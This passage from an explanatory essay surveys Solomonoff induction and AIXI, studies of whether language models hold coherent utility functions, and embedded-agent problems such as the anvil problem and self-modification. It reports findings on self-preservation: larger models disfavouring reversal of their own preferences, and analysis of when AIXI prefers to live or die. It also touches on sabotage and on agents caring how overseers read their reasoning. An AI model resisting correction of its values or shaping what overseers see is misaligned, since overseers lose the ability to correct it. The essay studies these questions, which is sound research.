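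The context-tree result is the most convincing because it compares a network with a known optimum. It shows that ordinary training can produce Bayesian forecasts, but only for a set of hypotheses far smaller than all computable ones. Grau-Moya and colleagues say they can't guarantee that their networks have Solomonoff induction's universality. When the sequences were four times as long as those in training, the transformers' predictions became much less accurate, while the LSTMs performed best.

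Others have since extended the method. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland report that Cowsik and colleagues (2026) let the generator of random programs evolve along with the network. Shaw and colleagues (2026) train a network to approximate the minimum description length principle, which prefers the hypothesis that gives the shortest combined description of itself and the data.

Language models train on human writing instead of the output of random programs. Grau-Moya and colleagues regard this as an advantage in practice, because human text is much more relevant to the tasks people care about. They also suggest that in-context learning may be a sign that the models roughly approximate Solomonoff induction. Genewein and colleagues argue similarly in their DeepMind report that pretraining on internet-scale data can count as universal compression with limited resources, and that it gets better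 with scale.

But the training data also determines what the network approximates. After heads, tails, heads, tails, heads, tails, the network trained on the bag of coins still gives heads a probability of 50%, because no coin in the bag alternates. Solomonoff induction would soon predict the alternation. The argument from minimising the loss therefore suggests that a language model approximates a Bayesian mixture over whatever produces human text, which updates as Solomonoff induction does but starts from a different prior. Human text describes a huge variety of processes, including many programs, so the difference may be small in practice. Showing that a language model approximates a prior over all computable worlds would require a further argument about what networks do beyond their training data.

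### Nearly right on average

No real network reaches the minimum loss, so it also matters how a network that comes close performs. Li and Teng (2026) prove in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* that falling slightly short does little harm on average but may be disastrous in a particular environment.

Suppose one in every million binary sequences begins with a certain opening. A network could treat the next 1,000 symbols after this opening as coin flips, which adds at most 1 bit of loss per symbol. Averaged over all sequences, the added loss is at most 1,000/1,000,000 = 0.001 bits, which is too small to notice. But in an environment that always begins with this opening, the network would guess at random 1,000 times in a row, while the ideal predictor might be right almost every time.

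If the network's average loss is η bits above the minimum, its extra squared error averaged over environments is at most about 0.69η. In a single environment with prior weight w, the extra error can be on the order of η/w. Under the universal prior, this worst case doubles with each additional bit of the environment's complexity. Li and Teng think this gap between average and worst-case error helps explain why models with excellent benchmark scores can fail in rare situations. Their theorem shows that a near-perfect average is no evidence against such failures, but it doesn't show that trained networks fail in this way.

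Their results also suggest that training more on the rare cases that matter would help. If 1% of the training sequences come from an important family of tasks, the part of the error bound that depends on η is on the order of 100η for that family, however rare the family was before.

The choice of universal computer matters more here than for exact Solomonoff induction. If translating between two machines takes c bits, training a network with one machine's prior and testing it with the other's may multiply its error term by up to $4^c$, which is about a million when c is 10. This factor doesn't grow with the amount of data, but at that size it makes the bound useless in practice.

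### Why a learner needs a bias

Training data alone can't explain why a network predicts well on anything new. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) illustrates this with an unknown function that maps each whole number from 0 to 18 to a whole number in the same range. In the three examples given, it maps 4 to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11. About 288 quintillion functions ($19^{16}$) fit these examples, and each possible output for 0 occurs in exactly one in 19 of them.

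Most people would guess that the function returns its input, so the answer is 0. But the function

$$f(x)=x+(x-4)(x-8)(x-11)\pmod{19}$$

also fits all three examples, and its answer is 9. (The "mod 19" means that only the remainder after dividing by 19 counts.) Learning theory recommends choosing from a small set of candidates, since a rule from a small set is less likely to fit by luck. The functions of the form ax + b are such a set, with 361 members. So are the functions of the form x³ − 4x² + ax + b, which also number 361 and include the strange one. The second set looks contrived, but only to someone who already prefers some functions to others.

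This is a "no free lunch" theorem. A learner that does better than chance on some functions has to do worse on others, so it needs a bias that doesn't come from the data. The bias can't come only from past experience either, because predicting the next kind of function from earlier kinds is a problem of the same form.

Solomonoff's answer is to favour short programs. Philosophers including Tom Sterkenburg have challenged the idea that this is the gold standard for learning from experience. One major difficulty, which is also behind AIXI's bad priors, is that a program's length depends on the programming language. A theorem by Grau-Moya and colleagues, similar to an earlier one by Sterkenburg, makes the problem worse. Under mild conditions, one can draw programs from almost any computable distribution and still get a universal prior, because the result is the ordinary prior of some other universal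 computer. This lets one favour interesting programs when making training data, but it also means that one learns little about what a prior favours from knowing that it is universal.

Ebtekar and colleagues respond by treating simplicity as relative rather than absolute. They favour hypotheses that are easy to reach from an "information vantage point", meaning everything the learner already has access to. For example, the full text of *Hamlet* is long, but someone with an internet connection can get it with a one-line command. In their theory, the universal computer can look things up in a store of background information q, and a hypothesis is simple if a short program can produce it using q. The choice of language then hardly matters, because any language the learner knows is in the store.

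Their Theorem 3 compares this version of Solomonoff induction, $M^q$, with a rival predictor $\mu_p$ whose code is p. For any data x,

$$L(M^q,x)-L(\mu_p,x)\;\le\;MI^q(p:x)+c$$

where L is the total loss and c depends only on the universal computer. $MI^q(p:x)$ is the number of bits that $M^q$ would save on x if it could also read p. Suppose the data are the results of tomorrow's 1,000 coin flips. $M^q$ loses about 1,000 bits. A rival with the results already written into its code loses none, but its code contains 1,000 bits about the data that nobody has today. If the rival's code is already in q, or a short program can find it there, reading p saves very little, so the rival can't do much better than $M^q$. A long code is no advantage either unless its contents bear on the data.

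The theorem guarantees that no realistic alternative will predict much better than $M^q$, but not that $M^q$ will predict well. This seems a good answer to the question of which language to use, but it depends on ignoring computing time. Ebtekar and colleagues remark that, with infinite computation to search for good predictors, perhaps even Plato could have discovered the transformer. No program that can actually run has the same guarantee, because for any computable predictor there is another that takes about as long and confidently predicts the opposite, and on some data the second is always right. A real system can at most be guaranteed to do about as well as predictors that use far less computing power than it does.

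### Do networks have such a bias?

The theorem describes an ideal, so whether networks resemble it is an empirical question. Ebtekar, who works at AIXI Labs, and his colleagues call the evidence preliminary. They reject the popular explanation that neural networks succeed because they can approximate any function, since histograms can do that too.

A better clue comes from Buzaglo and colleagues (2024), who proved that a disproportionate share of a wide network's possible parameter settings compute functions that a much narrower network could also compute. Picking settings at random until one fits the data would therefore tend to produce a fairly simple function. But narrow networks are only loosely related to short programs, and developers don't pick settings at random. Jacot (2026) shows that, under certain assumptions, a measure of the size of a network's parameters is closely related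 to the size of the smallest circuit that computes the same function. Nobody knows yet whether ordinary training keeps this measure small.

The experiments with random programs also suggest a bias in the networks themselves. Many functions fit the training sequences but differ everywhere else, as in the example with 19 numbers, so the data can't fully explain why the networks did well on new sequences.

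Bakhtiarifard, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Learning in Deep Neural Networks using Tractable Algorithmic Complexity Analysis*, looked for simplicity in networks' parameters. They rounded the parameters to a few bits, cut the resulting grids of zeros and ones into blocks of at most four by four, and looked up how often small Turing machines print each block. Blocks that are printed often count as simple. By this estimate, a network's complexity falls as it learns and rises when it starts to memorise its training data. This fits the idea that learning is compression, but regular patterns in small blocks of parameters are very different from a preference for short programs. A network with a simple description might still make complicated predictions about the world.

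Together these results make some bias towards simplicity quite likely. They don't establish a prior over all computable worlds, the fourth of AIXI's features.

### An agent that predicts itself

Even a perfect predictor would lack the other half of AIXI, the planner, which has no counterpart in a language model's code. *Self-Predictive Universal AI* (Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues, 2023) defines an agent, Self-AIXI, that largely does without a planner. Self-AIXI predicts its own future actions as well as its percepts. It values each available action by the reward it expects if its later actions match its predictions, and it takes the action with the highest value. It therefore maximises only over its next action instead of over the whole tree of possible futures.

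Suppose going left gives a reward of 0.6, while going right leads to a second choice between rewards of 1 and 0. AIXI assumes that it will choose well later, so it values going right at 1. If Self-AIXI predicts that it would make the better second choice only half the time, it values going right at 0.5 and goes left. If that forecast rises to 80%, it values going right at 0.8 and goes right. Self-AIXI is using knowledge of its own habits, though this looks like planning. Similarly, an experienced chess player avoids a type of position because he usually loses from it.

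The method might also fail in this example, because an agent that always goes left never faces the second choice and so may never learn that it would choose well. Catt and colleagues prove that Self-AIXI converges to AIXI, but Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, describe some of the proof's assumptions as ad hoc. They claim to show without such assumptions that Self-AIXI's performance eventually comes within a margin ε of the best possible. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* proves that for a certain environment and universal computer, Self-AIXI never converges to AIXI. The last two results may be compatible, since an agent could perform nearly as well as possible without behaving like AIXI. It seems safest to conclude that self-prediction can replace planning under some conditions.

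Kim and Lee also present an agent that predicts its total future reward directly, without forecasting what it will observe. They prove that this agent too becomes nearly optimal in the long run. The theorem that capable agents contain world models doesn't rule this out, because it applies to agents that can pursue many different goals.

These agents bring the theory closer to language models. A language model trained on tasks by reinforcement learning reads a history that includes its own earlier actions and predicts what to do next. Genewein and colleagues infer that the predictor could in principle do most of what AIXI does, which gives some theoretical support to training one huge predictor first. But Self-AIXI still compares the values of its possible actions at every step, whereas a language model normally draws its next token from its own forecast. Reinforcement learning may make the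 forecast reflect something like this comparison by making successful actions more likely. Self-AIXI shows that an agent can plan well without a full search, but it doesn't show that language models do so.

### A fair comparison

Since AIXI's fair counterpart is an architecture with its training algorithm rather than a finished model, one should also count the parameters differently when a network compresses data. The sender and the receiver could start with the same untrained network and train it on each piece of data as soon as both have seen it, so the receiver would never need a copy of the parameters. The size of the compressed data would be the length of the training code plus the sum of all the losses, including the large ones at the start. Solomonoff's bounds are about the same kind of total.

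Genewein and colleagues accordingly propose scoring a system over its whole lifetime, and this is where current practice differs most from the theory. Solomonoff induction never stops learning, whereas a language model's parameters normally stop changing when training ends. Anything the model learns later from a conversation is lost when the conversation ends, unless other software stores it. Genewein and colleagues list continual learning, very long contexts and robust planning among the clear practical limits of today's models. The theory has a similar gap, because Li and Teng's guarantees for networks that learn from finite data hold only when the test sequences are as long as the training sequences. They suggest combining pretrained predictors with continual learning.

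Computing time is another difference. Solomonoff induction runs every hypothesis for as long as it takes, but a transformer does a fixed amount of computation for each token. As Grau-Moya and colleagues point out, a network would naively need 1,000 layers to imitate a program that runs for 1,000 steps. Transformers can learn shortcuts for some kinds of computation, and writing out their reasoning gives them more steps. Neither helps with a hypothesis that has no shortcut and needs more steps than the model has time to write out.

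## Do today's AI systems act as if they had a utility function?

Nobody writes a utility function into a language model, but the model's choices might still fit one. Some utility function fits any behaviour, so researchers need to test whether a fairly simple function, inferred from some of a model's choices, predicts the rest.

Suppose a model, asked to choose, picks a cure for malaria over a new opera house. If it acts as though it had a utility function, it should make the same choice when someone rewords the question or lists the opera house first. If it also picks the opera house over a car park, it should pick the cure over the car park. Its choices between gambles, or between different amounts of the same thing, should fit the same scale. The ranking should also have some effect on how the model carries out tasks, because a system could answer every question consistently and still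 do nothing to bring about the outcomes it ranks highest.

### A scale for 500 outcomes

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, put questions of this kind to 23 language models, from very small open ones to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They wrote short descriptions of 500 outcomes, such as receiving a kayak, a 10% fall in global poverty, and an asteroid devastating the Earth. Each question offered two outcomes, and the model had to answer "A" or "B". They asked each question repeatedly and in both orders to estimate how often the model chose each outcome. Since 500 outcomes make 124,750 pairs, they asked about only a sample, concentrating on pairs where earlier answers suggested a close choice.

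They then fitted a formula that goes back to the psychologist Louis Thurstone. It gives each outcome x a utility that fluctuates from one question to the next around an average $\mu_x$, with variance $\sigma_x^2$. The chance that the language model chooses x over y is

$$\Phi(d),\qquad d=\frac{\mu_x-\mu_y}{s},\qquad s^2=\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2$$

Here d is the distance between the two averages, measured in standard deviations of the difference, and Φ, the cumulative normal distribution, turns this distance into a probability. Suppose three outcomes have averages of 2, 1 and 0, each with a variance of 0.5. The formula predicts that the language model will choose the best over the middle one 84% of the time, the middle one over the worst 84% of the time, and the best over the worst 98% of the time. A researcher could estimate the averages without asking about the last pair, then ask about it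 to test whether the 98% prediction is right.

These predictions were more accurate for more capable models. Mazeika and colleagues measured capability with MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Cyclic preferences were rarer in more capable models and made up less than 1% of the sampled triples in the largest ones. An agent that settled every pair by tossing a coin would produce cycles in a quarter of triples. More capable models also valued gambles closer to the average value of their possible results, even when the models had to judge the probabilities themselves, as with an election.

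The larger models valued intermediate steps by their likely results. This pattern disappeared when Mazeika and colleagues substituted absurd probabilities, such as hard work reducing the chance of a promotion. When they asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

This is far more informative than the function that Shah built to fit any policy. About 1,000 fitted numbers represent 124,750 possible comparisons, and the fit was noticeably worse for small models, so a good fit was not guaranteed. But many of the comparisons were easy. For example, a system trained on human writing can predict that people would rather receive a kayak than be hit by an asteroid. The larger models' utilities also resembled each other, which Mazeika and colleagues tentatively attribute to overlapping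 pretraining data. A model could get a fairly consistent scale just by reporting what people tend to prefer.

Their more surprising results are harder to explain this way. They asked about different numbers of lives in different countries, fitted a curve for each country, and used the curves to calculate how many lives in one country had the same utility as one life in another. GPT-4o's answers implied that it would give up roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life.

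### Changing the question

Mazeika and colleagues found that superficial changes to the questions hardly affected the utilities of GPT-4o and its smaller version, GPT-4o-mini. They translated the questions into six other languages, added typing errors, relabelled the options, and put long software logs before the questions.

These checks all required the model to choose. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, tested GPT-4o with and without that requirement. When they asked it to compare lives in 11 countries on a four-point scale with no neutral option, it favoured some countries over others, as before. When they used a five-point scale with "no preference" in the middle, it chose "no preference" in every comparison.

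It isn't obvious which of these answers shows what GPT-4o prefers. Its developers may have trained it to say that all lives are equal, in which case forcing a choice bypasses a trained response. Or forcing a choice may bring out faint associations that would have no effect if the model could decline to choose. Khan and colleagues didn't calculate exchange rates, so they haven't shown how a neutral option would affect the ten-to-one figure. But a strong preference for Japanese lives is hard to reconcile with consistent neutrality, unless something in the model suppresses the preference when a neutral answer is available.

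They also found that five leading models of the time were inconsistent on a set of 180 questions from international opinion surveys. Listing the answers in reverse order, or asking for a number instead of an answer's full text, often changed the responses by more than the typical difference between countries. Asking the models for reasons before they rated job applicants' cover letters changed their ratings for several cultural traits.

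Mazeika and colleagues noticed that the order of the outcomes affected some answers. When GPT-4o had no clear preference, it tended to answer "A" whichever outcome came first, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to answer "B". They interpret this as how the models express indifference when the format doesn't let them say so, and counting such answers as 50–50 improved the fit. Their interpretation is plausible, but averaging over both orders cancels a position bias whatever causes it. The same answers could also come from a gap in the model's preferences, which only Thornley's test of slightly improving one outcome would reveal.

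### Changing the outcomes

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, systematically improved and worsened outcomes, though they were looking for reversals rather than gaps. They took outcomes from the set Mazeika and colleagues used and had Claude Opus 4.6 turn each into a ladder by writing three weaker and three stronger versions. A ladder might run from a drug that slightly eases a disease to one that cures it. After people and GPT-5.5 checked the ladders, the researchers kept 100 and had the models compare every step with 30 other outcomes.

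A model fails one of these tests if it chooses a better version of the outcome on the ladder less often than a worse one, and passes otherwise. An agent with a gap in its preferences can pass, because its choices may stay the same as the outcome improves.

| Model | Passed without reasoning | Passed with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |

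Every model did better when given time to reason, and the middle-sized one did best. Ajayi and colleagues conclude that earlier work overstated how coherent these systems are, and that coherence does not simply emerge as models become more capable.

They acknowledge that their test is very demanding. Each ladder has six steps up, and an agent that gets any step wrong fails the ladder. An agent that got each step right 91% of the time, independently, would pass only 57% of ladders. So an agent can have a low pass rate even if a scale predicts most of its choices.

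Newer models do seem to have such a scale. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, fitted Thurstone's formula to seven recent models' choices about religions, animal species, countries and policies. The fitted formula correctly predicted an average of 94% of the choices left out of the fitting, and at least 88% for every model and subject. So these systems probably rank outcomes fairly reliably when the differences are large and much less reliably when they are small.

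The remaining inconsistencies might be random noise around a single ranking. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) tests this with a rule called strong stochastic transitivity. If a model chooses A over B 70% of the time and B over C 80% of the time, it should choose A over C at least 80% of the time. Models' choices broke this rule more often than noise would explain, including those of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b on dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should spare. According to the paper, this is because the choices reflect several rankings.

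However, the paper treats this rule as a property of all models with random utilities, even though the formula Mazeika and colleagues used can break it. Suppose A's utility varies a lot, while B's and C's are nearly constant. With average utilities of 2, 1 and 0 and standard deviations of 3, 0.5 and 0.5, A beats B 63% of the time and B beats C 92% of the time, but A beats C only 74% of the time. The three options still have just one ranking. Breaking the rule is therefore evidence against simple noise, but not necessarily against a single utility scale.

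*Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) includes a weaker test, which requires only that one ranking agree with the more frequent choice in every pair. No model passed on all 12 sets of moral vignettes, but each model did better on this test than on the two alternatives. One alternative allowed a mixture of several rankings, and no model satisfied it on most of the sets. This result seems to contradict *Multiple latent orderings*, but the two papers use different dilemmas and standards. A mixture of rankings might predict choices better than a single ranking even if those choices violate the exact constraints of a strict test.

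### From answers to work

Zhou and Ackerman then tested whether a model works harder for outcomes that it ranks highly. They told the seven models to write an essay, a grant abstract, a technical incident report or a translation for a competition, and said that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the entry won. The outcome came from the top third of the model's own ranking in one version of the task and from the bottom third in the other. Other language models judged which piece was better without knowing what was at stake.

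The pieces written for a preferred outcome won 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. The models could have done better, since their work won 76.8% of the time when the instructions urged them to make an effort. The sponsor did have some effect. When it promised to fund something harmful, the work got worse and won only 40.5% of the time against work written with no sponsor.

This result is the strongest evidence here against treating fitted utilities as goals. An agent that maximised such a utility, and believed the offer, would work harder for a better prize. The models may not have believed the offer, although the effect of harmful prizes suggests that they took some account of it. The difference between lives in one country and lives in another may also be too small to matter to them. But offering a preferred outcome didn't improve the work even compared with offering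 nothing.

An older set of models also made choices that conflicted with what they said. *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts* (2026) compared how much models said they trusted people and algorithms with which of the two they relied on when something was at stake. In all but two of the models, the stated and revealed biases were opposite. Most said they trusted the human more but then chose the algorithm.

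*AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) gives more support to Mazeika and colleagues. It examined models' choices between realistic tasks and again found that more capable models had stronger and more coherent preferences. This is compatible with Zhou and Ackerman's findings, because a model can choose consistently between tasks without working harder at the one it prefers.

### Consistent and inconsistent mistakes

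One can also study how systems fail. A capable system with the wrong goal should make mistakes that consistently serve that goal, whereas a system without a stable goal should make mistakes that vary. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, compared the two kinds of failure by splitting a model's error on each task into two parts:

$$\text{error}=\text{bias}^2+\text{variance}$$

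Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers differ between attempts. "Error-incoherence" is the share of the error that comes from variance.

Suppose the right answer is 10 and a model answers 12 half the time and 16 the other half. Its average is 14, so its squared bias is 16. Each answer is 2 away from the average, so the variance is 4. The total error is 20, and error-incoherence is 4/20, or 20%. An improved model answers 9 and 13 equally often. Its average is 11, its squared bias is 1, its variance is still 4, and its error-incoherence is 4/5, or 80%. The second model's answers vary as much as the first's, so it counts as more incoherent only because it has less bias.

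Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and several sizes of Qwen3, all released in 2025. The tasks included science and general-knowledge questions, software repairs, and questions about AI safety, usually with at least 30 attempts per question. For multiple-choice questions, they used a version of the split that applies to probabilities.

On every kind of task, errors were more incoherent when models reasoned for longer. Harder questions take longer, but difficulty doesn't fully explain the pattern, because it also appeared among attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were about as accurate as the shorter ones, but much more of their error came from variance. A larger reasoning budget slightly reduced incoherence in all but one model, so longer reasoning is not necessarily the cause. An attempt may run long because the model's reasoning has become confused.

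Larger Qwen3 models were less incoherent on easy questions and tended to be more incoherent on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained small transformers to imitate an algorithm that moves step by step towards the minimum of a function. As the transformers got larger, their bias fell faster than their variance, which means they learned to aim for the minimum sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

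Averaging several attempts reduces variance without affecting bias. If the improved model in the example averages 16 independent answers, its variance falls from 4 to 0.25 and its error-incoherence from 80% to 20%. An agent acting in the world often can't undo what it has done, so it can't average several attempts and needs another way to correct its errors.

Hägele and colleagues expect the failures of advanced AI to look more like industrial accidents than like the pursuit of a wrong goal. They also argue that systems that optimise anything are vanishingly rare among all possible systems. The second argument is weak because systems that can do arithmetic are also vanishingly rare, and training still produces them.

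Their measure also provides little evidence about whether a system has goals. It needs a known right answer, so it can't be applied directly to open-ended aims. A system that always makes the same mistake scores zero, whether or not the mistake serves a purpose, and a saboteur that chose a different wrong answer each time would score high. The study doesn't test what happens when developers reward the wrong thing. Hägele and colleagues worry that the bias built into the reward would then come to dominate as systems improve, because a more capable system would pursue the mistaken objective more accurately.

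### Learned rewards and shards

If a system doesn't have a fixed utility function with a planner around it, something else must explain the regularities in its choices. Critics of the fixed-function view call an agent that does have this structure a "wrapper mind", and they begin by asking where its utility function would come from.

Suppose someone wants a machine to make as many paperclips as possible. If its utility depends on what it sees, it will keep looking at paperclips rather than look away to make more. If its utility depends on its internal picture of the world, the designers have to know in advance how that picture will represent a paperclip, and the function may stop working when the machine learns to represent things differently. The critics conclude that an agent in a complicated world will need a learned reward model, which is trained on examples to estimate how good a situation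 is. Designers can write down the real objective of a simple game, but AlphaGo still learned to evaluate unfinished positions, whereas Deep Blue used an evaluation that people had written.

A learned reward model can rank familiar outcomes as consistently as a fixed utility function. But it will probably be unreliable in unfamiliar situations, and a planner that searches for high scores will tend to find its errors. An agent that plans this way might take a bizarre action because its reward model wrongly gives that action a high score, and then behave differently after further training, whereas AIXI's objective would stay the same.

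Mazeika and colleagues have shown that training can change a language model's fitted utilities. They trained a small Llama model to choose as a simulated citizens' assembly would, and its agreement with the assembly on new questions rose from 73% to 91%. But a learned objective might become fixed later. In the same study, larger models gave lower ratings to futures in which their preferences had been reversed, especially when those preferences were strong. Mazeika and colleagues stress that this doesn't show current models resist such changes.

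Shard theory, which the AI researchers Quintin Pope and Alex Turner set out in 2022, departs further from the idea of a single utility function. According to this theory, reward strengthens whatever internal processes led to the rewarded action, rather than becoming the agent's goal. Training therefore produces many separate drives, or "shards", each active in situations like those in which it formed. A household robot might acquire one drive that is active near a dirty floor and another near a crying child. If it met both at once, its choice would depend on which cues were stronger, and a cue that made no difference to the stakes could change that choice.

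*Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) found context-dependence of roughly this kind. The study had a model play several characters and fitted a separate utility scale to each character's choices among 6,000 tasks. The scales differed by topic, and the "evil" character's scale conflicted with several of the others. The effect of harmful prizes in Zhou and Ackerman's competition is also consistent with context-dependence. Developers train models to refuse to help with harm, so a cue associated with harm could activate a learned aversion even though the model's ranking of countries has no effect on its work.

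On the other hand, Mazeika and colleagues found that long software logs barely affected the utilities. Defenders of shard theory could reply that the logs don't activate any competing drive. They may be right, but the theory will be hard to test until they say in advance which cues should matter. A single utility function that takes the instructions into account could also describe all the characters, but it would save little work because fitting it would require questioning the model again for every new character.

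### Reconciling the results

Most of these findings are compatible. A language model can have a fairly stable ranking in forced choices, express neutrality when that is allowed, put outcomes that differ only slightly in the wrong order, and write no better an essay for an outcome it ranks highly. Hägele and colleagues study the spread of its mistakes, not whether its preferences are transitive. Today's models therefore act as if they had a utility function in certain kinds of choices, but there is little evidence that one function governs their behaviour as a whole.

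The studies disagree more about whether coherence increases with capability. Mazeika and colleagues and *AI Revealed Preferences* find that it does, while Ajayi and colleagues do not. The range of models tested may explain part of the disagreement. Mazeika and colleagues included models with as few as half a billion parameters, which may have misunderstood many of the questions. Once a model understands the questions, making it larger may improve coherence less than giving it time to think. If so, future systems that reason more should give more consistent answers, but we couldn't infer from this that they are acquiring a single goal.

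The coherence arguments give us reason to look for such a goal where training punishes waste, so long tasks are a more promising place to look than questionnaires about kayaks and asteroids. An agent that reliably finishes long tasks has to correct its own errors, so its variance must be low, at least for the results its developers check. It may then behave much as if it had a utility function for finishing the task, while its other preferences remain weak or depend on context. Researchers could test whether the same utility function extends beyond the task by fitting one to an agent's choices during some long projects and using it to predict what the agent will give up in others.

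## What does AIXI get wrong about a machine that is part of its world?

An AI system runs on computers that can overheat or break, and people can switch it off, copy it or edit it. AIXI's definition leaves all of this out, because AIXI and its world exchange only actions and percepts.

A real machine running something like AIXI couldn't discover that it is part of its world. Its hypotheses all receive the agent's actions as input, so in each one the actions come from outside the world it describes. None of the hypotheses can contain AIXI either, because they are computable and AIXI is not.

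*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) illustrates the difference with two characters. Alexei plays a video game. He sees the screen, presses buttons, can hold the whole game in his head, and never has to think about himself. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to change. She is smaller than that world and made of the same materials, so the world can damage or copy her, and she can alter herself. AIXI is a good theory of Alexei, but every real machine is in Emmy's position. Researchers call such a machine an embedded agent.

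### The anvil problem

The best-known objection is that a robot controlled by an approximation of AIXI might drop an anvil on its own computer to see what happens. AIXI considers no hypothesis in which the computer produces the agent's choices, so it would have no reason to protect the computer.

AIXI has something like a concept of death. In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) interpret AIXI's probability of receiving no further percepts as its estimate of its chance of dying. They prove that AIXI treats death exactly like entering a state in which it receives zero reward forever.

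Whether AIXI prefers to live or die therefore depends on the range of rewards its designers choose. If it expects a reward of 0.6 per cycle while alive, it prefers to live, because death is worth 0. If the designers subtract 1 from every reward, it expects −0.4 per cycle while alive and prefers to die. The same subtraction would make no difference to an agent that never expected its percepts to end. Martin and colleagues tentatively suggest using this as a safety device, since an agent with only negative rewards would destroy itself once it was competent enough, but they admit that a suicidal machine would bring its own risks.

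They also show that AIXI treats its own survival as evidence that its surroundings are safe. For example, a robot might work under a loose ceiling that has a 10% chance of destroying it in each cycle. It starts with equal belief in this hypothesis and in an otherwise identical one in which the ceiling is safe. After surviving ten cycles, it gives the dangerous hypothesis a probability of 26%, and after fifty cycles, 0.5%. The ceiling is as dangerous as ever, but the only evidence for the danger would be the robot's destruction, which it can't learn from. This false reassurance comes only from exposure to a danger, so an agent that never goes near a cliff gets none about cliffs.

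None of this connects the agent's death with its computer. In their paper on general utility functions, Wyeth and Hutter say they know of no strong argument that the missing probability tends to match a real chance of death. Critics of AIXI add that a program that predicts the past correctly and then stops when the anvil falls needs extra instructions for stopping, and that nothing in the agent's experience supports those instructions.

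Defenders reply that the percepts don't have to stop. A black screen and the lowest reward from now on would have the same effect on AIXI's decisions as an end to percepts, and a computable world can easily produce both. AIXI might learn from cameras and mirrors that crushing a camera makes the picture go black, so it would protect its own camera.

I think this answers only part of the objection. Suppose the camera and the reward sensor are in the robot, while the processor is in a box across the room. AIXI could learn to protect the robot, but under every hypothesis it considers, its actions will continue whatever happens to the box.

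Cole Wyeth has proposed a way to make AIXI protect the box too. Suppose engineers tamper with the processor so that the arm moves left when AIXI would have chosen right. Ordinary AIXI finds "left" in its record of past actions and learns nothing from it. Wyeth's version ignores that record, recalculates what it would have chosen, and notices that it chose right but the camera showed the arm moving left. After a few such experiments, it can infer that interfering with the box stops the arm from following its choices, and that an anvil would do so permanently.

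Wyeth proves that if the interference follows computable rules, this agent earns as much reward as AIXI would in a world with the interference built in. The agent never comes to believe that the box produces its choices. But the engineers have to do their harmless tampering before the agent gets access to anything heavy. Wyeth also says that the argument is solid only for a very good approximation of AIXI.

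Hutter has long argued that AIXI wouldn't drop the anvil, since people believed in immaterial souls for most of history and mostly got along fine. One answer is that pain protects people, and those who can't feel it often injure themselves badly. Designers could give AIXI a substitute for pain by lowering its reward whenever something strikes the box. This would probably work for dangers the designers had thought of.

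AIXI is therefore a poor guide to self-preservation in real machines. Whether it protects its computer depends on the reward scale, what its engineers have shown it, and how we define its behaviour after someone has tampered with it. A language model is trained on a great deal of text about computers and can describe the kind of hardware it runs on. We can't infer from AIXI whether such a system would be careless with its hardware or defend it.

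### Code that others can read

In *Failures of an Embodied AIXI*, Nate Soares describes a game that an agent can win only by changing its own program. A robot called Rob has goods worth $1, and another called Omega has goods worth $100. Omega will trade if it can verify that Rob is about to drop its goods. Omega can't work out what an enormous program will do, so it checks only the first eight registers (storage slots) of Rob's computer. It trades only if they contain a few simple instructions to drop the goods and then wait.

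A short hand-written program can win by putting the right instructions in the registers. AIXItl, the version of AIXI with limits on time and program length, can't win no matter how many times it plays, because it controls only the register that holds its output, and its own code occupies the registers that Omega reads.

One commenter suggested treating a program as a single action. The computer would run whatever program AIXItl output, then reload AIXItl from a backup. AIXItl could learn which program satisfies Omega without ceasing to be AIXItl. This seems to solve the game as stated, although it would need a further trick if Omega objected to the backup. Soares preferred to study self-modification in models designed for it, since an agent that rewrites itself freely loses the guarantees that made AIXI attractive.

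He also gave a more realistic example, in which the other player measures heat. Rob and Omega get 2 points each if they cooperate. Rob can get 3 by exploiting Omega, but must first do a heavy calculation that warms its processor. If Rob gets hot, Omega becomes suspicious and refuses to cooperate, and both get 1. Rob should therefore skip the calculation and take the 2 points. AIXItl runs through a vast number of programs in every cycle whatever it decides, so it always runs hot and gets 1.

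Wyeth doesn't see why people find such cases so interesting, because they almost never occur in practice. He compares them to needing a doctor who will treat you only if a brain scan shows a certain pattern. Most people would fail that test too, because they can't control individual neurons. People can direct their attention, though, and Wyeth suggests giving AIXI a similar ability by letting an inner agent choose the computations of an outer one. He also points out that exact AIXI has no code for anyone to read, so the objection applies only to particular approximations.

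He is right that the games show less about AIXI than about how someone connects an approximation to its hardware. But "almost never" seems too strong for AI systems. Developers have a model's parameters, can run as many copies as they like, and often read the reasoning it writes out before it acts. An agent in that position has reason to care how it reaches a decision as well as what it decides, and AIXI's equation doesn't account for this.

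### Self-modification

Soares also complains more broadly that AIXI can't help us study machines that improve themselves. AIXI plans as if it will always choose actions by the same method. This is reasonable for an agent with unlimited computing power and nothing to gain from an upgrade. A real machine might acquire more hardware or redesign its own software, and people would want to know whether its goals would survive the change. Wyeth agrees that the original model doesn't cover this.

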